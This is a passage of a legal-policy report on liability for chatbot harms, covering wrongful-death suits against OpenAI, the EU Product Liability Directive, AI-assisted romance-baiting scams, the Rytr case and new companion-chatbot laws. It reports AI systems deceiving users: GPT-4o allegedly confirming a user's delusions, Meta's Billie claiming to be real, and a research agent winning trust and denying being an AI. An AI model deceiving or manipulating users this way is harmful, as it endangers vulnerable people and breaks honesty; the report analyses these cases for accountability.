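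More families have sued since. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* covered the case of Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias had died. By then, no ruling had been reported on whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused any of these deaths.

The Soelberg deaths are before two courts. Suzanne Adams, 83, lived with her son, Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker. Her estate's suit in state court, one of the 12 coordinated cases, also names OpenAI's partner Microsoft as a defendant, according to Fortune (2025). Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court on 29 December 2025. Both suits allege that GPT-4o confirmed his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him.

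OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the second case or wait for the state court. On 13 April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything. He decided only that two courts could hear related cases at the same time. He did not judge the claims themselves, though the headline of Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* could suggest that he did.

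His reasons are still relevant to proof. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. A duty to warn also depends on which risk the company knew about. Tests might have shown OpenAI the risk of self-harm but not the risk to a user's mother.

### What would have happened otherwise

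To prove causation, a plaintiff normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's wrong. The wrong doesn't have to be the only cause. In a design case, the court should ask whether a safer chatbot would probably have prevented the harm, not whether having no chatbot would have.

OpenAI's 100 referrals suggest that another referral might not have saved Adam Raine, but his parents argue that the chatbot should have stopped the conversation instead. OpenAI would have to explain why that would have failed too. His parents would have to show that he probably would not have gone on to take his own life anyway, whether with another chatbot, a web search or no help at all.

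Soelberg's mental illness can support either side's case. If his paranoia would have led to the same deaths without ChatGPT, OpenAI did not cause them. If it made him easier to push into violence, the eggshell skull rule means OpenAI cannot pay less on the grounds that a healthier man would have closed the app. The same medical records may fit both accounts. A psychiatrist could check whether the illness changed after the heavy use began, although heavy use may itself be a symptom.

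A user's own decision can also break the causal link. American courts have traditionally applied this rule to suicide, with exceptions such as when a hospital has custody of a patient. Garcia conceded that Character.AI had no physical custody of her son, but Conway found a possible duty because the company had released a product with a foreseeable risk it could control. Adams was the victim of a decision by her son, who was the one using ChatGPT. Product liability law in many states protects bystanders as well as customers, but her estate still has to show a causal link between the chatbot's words and his actions.

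A design can be defective even if hardly anyone can prove that it hurt them. In the invented example, a character that dropped its role would prevent four of ten injuries. Without other evidence, each of the ten families can show only a 40% chance that the better design would have prevented their relative's injury. A court that requires more than 50% could reject all ten claims, and the company would pay nothing for the four injuries its design caused. Evidence about an individual can raise the chance above 50%. If a user wrote that he wanted to call his sister and the character talked him out of it, he was probably one of the four.

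Chat logs are unusually good evidence of this kind. They can show when a subject first came up, who raised it, how the chatbot answered and whether a safeguard operated. Charbel Habib told KQED that "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son Mathias's ChatGPT sessions. The logs could show whether Mathias or ChatGPT introduced the words, but not what he had read elsewhere, what his friends said to him or how seriously he took each reply.

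The company usually has the most complete copy of the chat logs. Adams's estate based its complaint on conversations that Soelberg had posted on social media, and it alleged that OpenAI would not hand over the complete history. Courts can order disclosure, as a San Francisco judge did in a separate stalking case in April 2026. The judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers her former boyfriend's logs within about a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Partial logs can misleadingly favor either side, since a plaintiff may select the worst hour and a company may count every time the chatbot gave a hotline number without showing what came after.

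A developer that has kept the old model can rerun a conversation to test whether a change would have prevented a reply. Suppose the chatbot encourages the user in 30 of 1,000 reruns of the same exchange, but in only 2 of 1,000 after the company adds an instruction. The instruction would then probably have prevented the original reply. But the user might have done the same thing after a better reply, and rerunning the conversation can't test that.

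Wongbandue's case is easier in this respect, because Meta would struggle to argue that he would have been running for that train anyway.

### The new European directive

The EU will soon make some of this easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The new directive expressly includes software, even if people use it online and pay nothing. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

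A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the product's ability to keep learning, and the needs of the people it is meant for. A companion chatbot for widowed people would therefore have to be safe enough for people in grief. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not savings lost to fraud or unhappiness that falls short of an illness.

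Injured people still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive helps them in several ways:

- If they present a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If they prove a defect and the harm is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

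The company can rebut each presumption. The last one will probably matter most in countries such as Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be convinced of a fact, not just find it more likely than not. It may help a family like the Raines less. The complexity of a language model can explain why they can't find the faulty part, but it has little to do with why it's uncertain what a teenager would have done after a different reply.

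The directive also leaves room for the argument over speech and design. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case under the old law, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company will surely compare a harmful reply to that advice. An injured user could answer that the software that generates the replies is itself a product, while the newspaper's paper and ink did not cause the mistake.

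Companies also have a development-risk defence, under which they are not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while they controlled the product. A company cannot rely on it merely because nobody could predict a particular reply. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. The defence would not cover an easily tested fault such as Billie's claim to be real. It might cover a kind of failure that no researcher had imagined, but only until someone discovered it, because a company that keeps running and updating a chatbot still controls the product. Member states may remove the defence for some products.

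The starting date will also cause disputes. A chatbot launched in 2024 stays under the old law unless the company later modifies it substantially, for example in a way that creates a new hazard. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a substantial modification, but changing a few lines in a system prompt could be harder to classify, even if the change makes a polite assistant flirtatious.

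### Suing a company that has no money

A family that proves defect, negligence and cause can still receive very little if the company is bankrupt. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. The service is to continue, and the buyer is to get adult users' data but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

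Bankruptcy stops most lawsuits against a company while a court sorts out its debts. Injured people usually rank behind lenders with a claim on particular assets, and if the business is sold, the buyer generally takes it free of old claims. Suppose $10 million of the sale price remains after those lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid, and the other creditors are owed $200 million. Each would receive five cents on the dollar, so a family with a $4 million award would get $200,000, though insurance might add to that. A state such as Kentucky can usually continue a consumer protection case and win an order against the company, but it also has to wait with the other creditors for any money.

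This explains much of the interest in Google's role. Garcia alleged that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a licence to Character.AI's model, about 80 times the winning bid for the platform. But Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. If a jury assigned 20% of the fault to Google and 80% to an insolvent Character.AI, the family might recover little more than 20% of the damages. Under the EU directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them.

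The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to be careful. A company with $30 million has no more to lose from causing $300 million of harm than from causing $30 million, a problem the economist Steven Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer that has to pay the claims has a reason to charge more for a dangerous product. The EU directive does not require companies to carry insurance. It allows member states to compensate victims from public schemes when the liable company is insolvent, but no state has to set one up.

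## Fraud and romance scams: when is the toolmaker complicit?

Fraud victims often cannot recover their money because nobody can find the swindler. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting, a kind of romance scam that ends in fake investments. Victims therefore seek compensation from the companies whose products the swindler used, such as the developer of a language model, the platform that carried the messages or the bank that moved the money.

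### How a romance-baiting scam works

Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside these operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking whom criminal syndicates had forced to work in guarded compounds. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers divide the scam into three stages:

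1. In the "hook", workers contact large numbers of strangers through dating apps, social media and text messages. They look for people who have money and seem lonely or trusting, and drop the rest.
2. In the "line", workers write to each target every day for weeks or months, posing as an attractive and successful friend or lover. They bring up investing gradually.
3. In the "sinker", a senior specialist takes over and persuades the target to put money into a fake trading platform. The platform shows false profits and often allows a small withdrawal, which encourages the victim to invest more. When he asks for the rest, the scammers invent fees until he runs out of money or gives up.

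In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages of the scam. Gressel and colleagues conclude that a language model could take over most of the labour, since nearly all of the work is done through text and much of it follows a script. The conclusion is reasonable, but the 87% figure comes from a single division, and the researchers identified more than 500 suspected scam sites.

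Researchers interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to improve their tone, translate and draft replies from the chat history. The researchers found these people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the scam compounds may not be typical. None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model, and that syndicates did not trust software with the final stage, where one mistake can waste weeks of work.

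### A chatbot against a human operator

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could handle the second stage alone. They asked volunteers, mostly from a university community, to exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers thought both partners were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a supporting role. Both kept the conversation platonic, and on the last day each tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

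The 22 volunteers who finished trusted the agent more than the human partner (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The agent persuaded 46% of them to install its app, compared with 18% for the human. A few volunteers suspected that the agent was an AI but accepted its denials, and one later described its company as "almost addictive".

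Ten volunteers complied with the agent and four with the human. With so few volunteers, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 68% for the agent and from 5% to 40% for the human. Each volunteer had both partners, so the strength of the result also depends on who complied with which request. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did.

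The comparison has other weaknesses. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app, which may have appealed to different people. The employees lacked a professional scammer's months of practice, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. Gressel and colleagues suggest that people less used to technology would be easier to deceive, though research on older people has found a smaller age gap for AI text than for voices or portraits.

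The trial makes it plausible that a model from early 2025 could hold a stranger's trust for a week at least as well as a briefly trained person. It can't show that the model would outperform a professional over three months. But developers have since released far more capable models, and a syndicate would find a model useful even if it were only as good as a worker, as long as it cost less.

In 2025, Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding sent AI-written phishing emails (messages made to look like they come from a trusted sender) to 108 older volunteers. About 11% of the volunteers clicked.

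### Why filters miss these conversations

Gressel and colleagues also tested three moderation tools, which developers use to screen messages, on 250 artificial conversations that imitated the first two stages of romance-baiting. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations. OpenAI's tool flagged 19% of the romance-baiting conversations. Even these flags were mistakes, such as a friendly joke about awkwardness flagged as harassment.

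The tools, which OpenAI and Google designed to find threats and other abusive language, checked one message at a time. A swindler who asks a widower how he slept writes much the same words as a friend would. The demand for money may come weeks later from another person in another app, where the model's developer can't see it. But the test doesn't show how well a filter built for this kind of fraud would work.

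A model can tell the truth about being an AI without detecting the fraud. The researchers gave the agent's instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each one whether it was an AI in five different ways, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers admitted it. Meta's Billie gave Thongbue Wongbandue the same false answer, but in the scam the person running the chatbot wanted it to lie. The developers could train their models to tell the truth when someone sincerely asks, though this would be worse for customers who want uninterrupted fiction. Such training would also protect victims whom no filter had identified.

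### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the number of internet crime complaints the bureau received in 2025 and the losses people reported.

| Type of complaint | All complaints | All losses | Complaints from people aged 60 or over | Their losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | 10,188 | $584 million |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | 16,926 | $3.52 billion |
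| Any crime, with a reference to AI | 22,364 | $893 million | 3,143 | $352 million |

People aged 60 or over filed 44% of the romance fraud complaints and reported 63% of the losses, an average of about $57,000 each. Their losses rose by half from 2024. The category also includes scammers who pose as a grandchild in trouble, so some of those complaints are not about romance. It probably misses many romance-baiting cases, because the FBI assigns each complaint to only one type of crime and may count a fake investment promoted by a supposed romantic partner as investment fraud.

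Only 626 romance fraud complaints, with losses of $19 million, mentioned AI. That is about 2% of the money lost to romance fraud, which is hard to reconcile with all 34 insiders using ChatGPT. The share is probably low because a complaint counts as AI-related only if it mentions AI, and a victim who thinks he wrote to a woman for three months has no reason to do so. The count can also be too high, since a swindler who typed every message himself but promised profits from an AI trading program could produce an AI-related complaint. The FBI introduced this category in 2025, so the figures can't yet show a trend.

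The FTC reports higher losses from romance scams, which rose by 22% in 2025 to $1.48 billion (its consumer alert misprints this as "million"). The $2,020 it gives as the loss per person must be the median, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives figures for the first nine months of the year that average almost $21,000 per report. The average is so much higher because a small number of people lose very large sums. The FTC's and FBI's totals can't be added together, since the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI.

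People aged 60 or over told the FTC they lost $3 billion to fraud of all types in 2025, five times as much as in 2020. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agency thinks the true figure was between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. The range is so wide because underreporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood", according to an FTC passage quoted in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026). Only 46% of fraud reports gave the victim's age. The FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), cites a finding that just 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation.

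These figures are good evidence that older people lose a lot of money to romance fraud, but they don't show how much of that loss was caused by AI. To estimate that, a researcher would need to know how many of the victims a syndicate would have reached and persuaded without AI.

### Knowledge and substantial assistance

A company is complicit in a fraud if it knows about the fraud and gives substantial assistance to the people committing it. American courts use roughly this test for aiding and abetting, following section 876(b) of the second Restatement of Torts.

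*Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) arose after a burglar killed a doctor who had surprised him. A federal appeals court held the burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, liable for the death, although she wasn't there and didn't know of any plan to kill. She had kept the accounts and typed letters for a business that she must have realised was selling stolen goods, and violence was a foreseeable result of burglary. Ordinary clerical work can therefore be substantial assistance if it continues for years and the person doing it knows what it is for.

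In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court applied the same approach to Twitter, Google and Facebook. The family of a victim of the Islamic State's massacre at an Istanbul nightclub argued that the companies had helped the group by letting its supporters use their services. The companies knew they did, but had given them no special treatment and had no particular connection to the attack. The court ruled for the companies. It also explained that stronger evidence of one of the two elements can make up for weaker evidence of the other.

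Suppose a swindler uses an ordinary chatbot once, to translate "I miss you" into Portuguese. Neither element of complicity is present, because the developer doesn't know what the message is for and any translation program could have produced it. The developer does know that some of its millions of users are swindlers, but that doesn't make it complicit, just as a shop isn't complicit merely because it knows some customers will misuse the kitchen knives it sells.

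A developer may become complicit once it has detected the abuse. Suppose an employee reviews an account and finds the same invented businesswoman professing love to 40 men and steering each towards a trading site. If the company closes the account that day, its earlier help was still innocent. If it leaves the account open for six months because the customer pays $200 a month, it is knowingly writing the swindler's letters, much as Hamilton typed letters for the burglar.

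Large, unusual orders can also be evidence of knowledge. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than his patients could have needed. Three years earlier, the Court had upheld the reversal of convictions of people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers, because there was no proof that the sellers knew of the distillers' conspiracy. A language model is more like sugar than morphine, since most people who buy it have lawful uses for it. But an account that keeps 40 false romances going is so unusual that, like the doctor's orders, it could be evidence that the seller knew about the crime.

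The hardest case is when software flagged the account but no employee reviewed the warning. *Bouck v. Meta* left unclear whether a program's warning counts as the company's knowledge. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule avoids part of this problem by forbidding substantial assistance from anyone who "knows or consciously avoids knowing" of certain violations. A company that told its staff not to open fraud alerts would break such a rule. But the rule covers only telemarketing, and most romance scams would fall outside it.

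### What AI companies can detect

Developers have reported that they sometimes find these accounts. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of accounts used to write and translate messages for a romance-baiting operation. It shared its findings with Meta, which concluded that the activity seemed to come from a new compound in Cambodia. In August 2025 Anthropic described a bot on the messaging service Telegram that offered several AI models, including Claude, to people running romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month.

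In cases like these, a developer whose filters fail can still check everything an account has written, how many people it seems to be writing to, and whether other accounts follow the same pattern. It can also share information with a platform that sees the victims' side. This is harder when another business stands between the developer and the swindlers, as with the Telegram bot, because the developer may see one customer instead of thousands.

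The reports are poor evidence of how much fraud the companies miss, because each company chooses which cases to publish and none says what share of scammers it catches. Gressel and colleagues were still hearing about daily use of ChatGPT in 2025, so bans had not kept the compounds out. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. That is a benefit, but one scammer's session may produce messages to dozens of people, so the ratio doesn't show whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

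A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it, can't see how people use their copies or take a copy back from a swindler. Whether it is complicit therefore depends mostly on what it knew when it released the model, and it will rarely have known of any particular fraud.

### The Rytr case

When a tool seems made for deception, a court might infer the maker's knowledge without evidence about any one customer. The FTC tested this idea on Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing service. One of the service's many functions produced testimonials and reviews.

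The FTC relied on the theory of "means and instrumentalities", under which a business breaks the law by giving others the means to mislead the public. The agency's September 2024 complaint alleged that Rytr's tool wrote detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input, and that its "likely only use" was to help people post fake ones. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The FTC also called the service an unfair practice. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC banned it from offering any service for writing reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented.

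By December 2025 one of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, was chairman, and the agency cancelled the ban. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which courts and the agency have accepted the theory:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive people.

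The FTC found that Rytr fitted none of them. The original complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing itself, or identify any false review that a customer had published. The tool had an honest use, since a real customer could edit its draft. A record of someone generating thousands of reviews did not establish that Rytr knew what happened to them. Ferguson had objected in his dissent that the theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters. The order also cites President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to review old settlements that burden AI innovation.

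The lack of publication is the best argument for the reversal, because an unpublished review deceives nobody. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because Rytr's tool allegedly supplied false details itself, such as the details of a holiday or how well a vacuum cleaner picks up dog hair. An honest user would also need only a few reviews. A subscriber who generates tens of thousands has not bought that many products, although the subscriber might be a software tester or an agency drafting text for clients. Rytr therefore had a reason to ask what the subscriber was doing, much as the drug company should have been worried by the size of the doctor's orders.

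The original order went further than necessary because it also took the tool away from honest users. The FTC could have required Rytr to limit how many reviews each subscriber could generate and to make subscribers supply the facts. *No More Rytr's Block*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, calls the agency's original theory "ambitious" but warns that reopening so many settlements makes the law less predictable for companies.

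The reversal does not protect a toolmaker that has detected a fraud and keeps helping, because the order keeps the test of what a supplier knows or has reason to know. The FTC has also made it a "top priority" to pursue companies that unlawfully facilitate foreign scams. In 2025 Paddle, a British payment processor with an American subsidiary, agreed to pay $5 million over allegations that it had collected money for technical-support scammers in Cyprus. Paddle had a business relationship with particular scammers whose customers the FTC could identify. An AI developer that knowingly kept serving a scam compound would resemble Paddle more than Rytr.

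### Platforms' income from scam advertisements

Platforms often know more about fraud than AI developers do, and they can make money from it directly. The Next Web's *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025* reports that nearly 60% of people who told the FTC they had lost money to a romance scam that year had first met the scammer on social media.

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* reports that Santa Clara County in California has since sued the company. Citing these documents, the county alleges that Meta earns about $7 billion a year in what it internally calls "violating revenue" and shows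 roughly 15 billion scam advertisements a day. Seven billion dollars would be about 3.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The county also alleges that internal "revenue guardrails" limited how strictly the company could police fraudulent advertisers.

Earning money from fraud doesn't prove knowledge of a particular fraud. But Reuters also reported that Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty, and that it charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more, to discourage them. An advertiser that Meta considered 90% likely to be a swindler could therefore keep buying ads at a higher price, and Meta kept the extra revenue. Meta had to identify these advertisers individually to charge them more, which is much closer to knowing about particular wrongdoers than having a general estimate of fraud.

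Income from scammers' ads also affects what precautions a platform can be expected to take. Under the Hand formula for negligence, the burden of stricter screening would ordinarily include lost advertising sales, but it should exclude sales to scammers because the company had no right to profit from fraud.

### Who has to refund the victim

A rule that holds companies liable only if they were complicit helps few victims, because victims rarely have evidence of what a company knew. Several governments have instead given banks and platforms duties that apply without such proof. In the United States, a customer tricked into authorising a payment usually has little right to a refund, as American Banker explains.

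| Place | Banks | Platforms | A victim who sent money to a false lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Must refund up to £85,000 of a payment that fraud induced, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half | Must act against fraudulent posts, but do not share the cost of refunds | Usually gets a refund for a transfer within the UK |
| Australia | Must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams | Have similar duties, with large fines for breaches | Can claim compensation if a company failed in its duties |
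| European Union (agreed in November 2025, not yet in force) | Must refund customers whom a swindler deceived by posing as their bank, and cover losses if their fraud controls were inadequate | Must repay the bank if they knew of the fraudulent content and left it up | Depends on showing that the bank's controls fell short |
| Singapore | Must cover some phishing losses if they failed in listed duties, with telecom companies next in line | Must follow government orders and codes against scams | Not covered, because the victim authorised the payment |

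The British scheme, which began in October 2024, gives victims the most certain refund. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly careless, unless vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect himself. This exception suits a confused or grieving victim better than the standard of a reasonable consumer.

The British refund scheme has a large gap for romance-baiting. Victims often move money to a cryptocurrency account in their own name before sending it to the swindler, and the scheme doesn't cover that first transfer or payments abroad. In the FBI's American data, complaints involving cryptocurrency account for 42% of romance fraud losses. The scheme also leaves the cost with the banks even when the fraud began elsewhere. Lloyds told American Banker that 68% of the frauds its customers report start on Meta's platforms. Having to refund victims gives Lloyds a strong reason to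 question suspicious payments, but it gives Meta no reason to remove the advertisement or profile that led to them.

The EU agreement lets a bank recover its money from a platform that was told of the fraudulent content and didn't remove it. This comes closest to complicity, since the platform pays for fraud it knew about and allowed. But it could also encourage platforms to make reporting difficult, unless regulators watch for that.

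Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, requires each company it covers to take reasonable steps against scams. A loss can be divided among all the companies that failed to do so, but a victim may have to show what a bank, a telecom company and a social network each did wrong. The duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it. Australians reported A$28.7 million in romance scam losses to the government's Scamwatch service in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Understand how criminals exploit online relationships and inflict heartache*.

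Singapore's shared-responsibility scheme doesn't refund victims of romance scams, but the police can intervene before the money is sent. Since July 2025, they have been able to order banks to restrict a person's account for 30 days at a time if they reasonably believe he is about to send money to a scammer and nothing else has persuaded him to stop. This overrides an adult's decision about his own money, but it is easier to justify than closing a lonely man's companion app, because the scam victim wants to help a woman who doesn't exist. The restriction can also save him from losing everything he has, and if the police are wrong, it only delays a payment.

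None of the four systems requires the developer of a language model to refund a fraud victim. A developer is usually too far from the payment to stop it, so making developers pay for every loss would be hard to defend. But when a developer bans an account for romance fraud, it may have the names of 40 men who still believe the woman the scammer invented is real. OpenAI voluntarily shared its findings about the Cambodian operation with Meta. A duty to pass on such warnings would be a small burden on developers, and a platform or bank could use them to reach those men before they sent more money.

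## Company rules and the laws that now set them

Billie broke none of Meta's internal rules when it told Thongbue Wongbandue that it was real. In the spring of 2025 hardly any law addressed such a claim directly either. Since then companies have tightened their rules, mostly for children, and states have begun turning some of those rules into law. "Rule" can mean several things here:

- A published policy tells the public what the company allows and promises.
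- An internal standard tells employees and contractors which replies to accept when they train and test the chatbot.
- A technical safeguard is training or software that prevents certain replies or makes them less likely.
- An enforceable duty is a requirement that a court or regulator can impose on the company.

Air Canada's published policy on bereavement fares was correct, but nothing stopped its chatbot from contradicting it. Even with a good policy, what a chatbot tells users depends on its safeguards. An injured user needs the company to have an enforceable legal duty, though breaking a published promise may also violate consumer law.

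### Meta's content standards

In August 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, according to the Reuters story as republished by Global News.

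Meta's standards allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations, wording that Senator Edward Markey quoted in a letter to the company. In one example, a chatbot could tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". It could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta later called the passages an error, but somebody had considered where to draw the line and written examples of what was and wasn't allowed. Markey also pointed out that the document repeatedly covered chatbot conversations with children, even though Meta claims to keep them off its platforms.

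The rules also allowed chatbots to make false statements. A chatbot could write a false story about a living public figure if it added that the story was untrue. It could tell someone that doctors treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, "because there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". The rules allowed romantic roleplay with adults, and Horwitz found no restriction on a chatbot claiming to be a real person or suggesting a meeting.

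Meta removed the passages about flirting with children from its internal standard after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman admitted that enforcement had been uneven and said the passages were inconsistent with the company's policies, which means the internal standard had contradicted Meta's published policy. Meta kept the provisions on false information and on romance with adults, which were the ones that bore on Wongbandue's death.

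Most of the changes Meta has announced since then concern teenagers. In August 2025 it began training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, in October it announced parental controls for AI characters, and in January 2026 it paused teenagers' access to the characters. In November 2026, Meta's Muse was still role-playing as real people in sexual conversations.

### Five companies' rules

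The table compares rules that five companies had announced by mid-2026. It includes Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, because Anthropic does not sell it as a companion.

| | ChatGPT | Meta's AI characters | Character.AI | Replika | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human | Contrary to its honesty rules | "AI" label, but the 2025 standards allowed the claim | Notice in each chat that the character is not real | Company tells users it is an AI | Must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks |
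| Romance with adults | Allowed, with limits on explicit content | Allowed | Allowed, without explicit content | Allowed, partly as a paid feature | Erotic chat banned |
| Romance with minors | Banned | Banned, and access to characters paused | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Adults only | Adults only |
| Crisis response | Refers users to helplines | Refers users to helplines | Refers users to helplines | Links to helplines | Detector displays helplines |
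| Long sessions | Break reminders | Daily reminders for teenagers on Instagram | Notice after an hour | No general limit | No general limit |
| Age checks | Software estimates age | Stated age and software estimates | Software estimates, with further checks in doubtful cases | Stated age | Stated age, and review of users who say they are minors |
| Contact with relatives | Alerts to linked parents, or to a contact an adult has named | Controls for parents | Activity summaries for parents | None | None |

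Nearly all the special protections apply to people who are under 18 or express suicidal thoughts. Wongbandue, who was 76 and looking forward to his trip, was in neither group. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adults name a trusted contact, but this feature covers a serious risk of self-harm, so it would not alert the wife of a confused man packing for a trip. The rule against chatbots denying that they are AI is the most likely to have helped him, and it requires no information about the user's age or health.

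### The first companion chatbot laws

New York acted first, in May 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reprints the law, which covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The law excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that its product is exempt.

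A covered company has two main duties. It must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice is required only once a day. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, regardless of how many users the company has.

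California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers any system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs", with exceptions for customer service, some video games and simple voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may include general chatbots not marketed as companions.

The California law has four main requirements:

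1. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, the company must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not.
2. The company must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services, and must publish its details.
3. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
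4. From July 2027 the company must report each year how many crisis referrals it made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law does not give adults this remedy. But the first requirement would be hard to apply to Billie, because Meta could argue that a reasonable person would have noticed the "AI" label, and the law makes no allowance for an adult with dementia. The law also does not expressly forbid a chatbot to contradict the notice when someone asks.

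The three-hour reminder would rarely reach an ordinary user, because even the heaviest user in the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab averaged less than half an hour a day. Wongbandue's correspondence with Billie was so short that he would probably have seen only opening notices. It is also unclear when a "continuing" interaction ends. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* asks whether a break of a few minutes would restart the three-hour count.

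### What the 2026 laws add

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by midyear but names only eleven. New Jersey, where Wongbandue lived, is not among them. Seven of the eleven require periodic reminders for adults as well as children.

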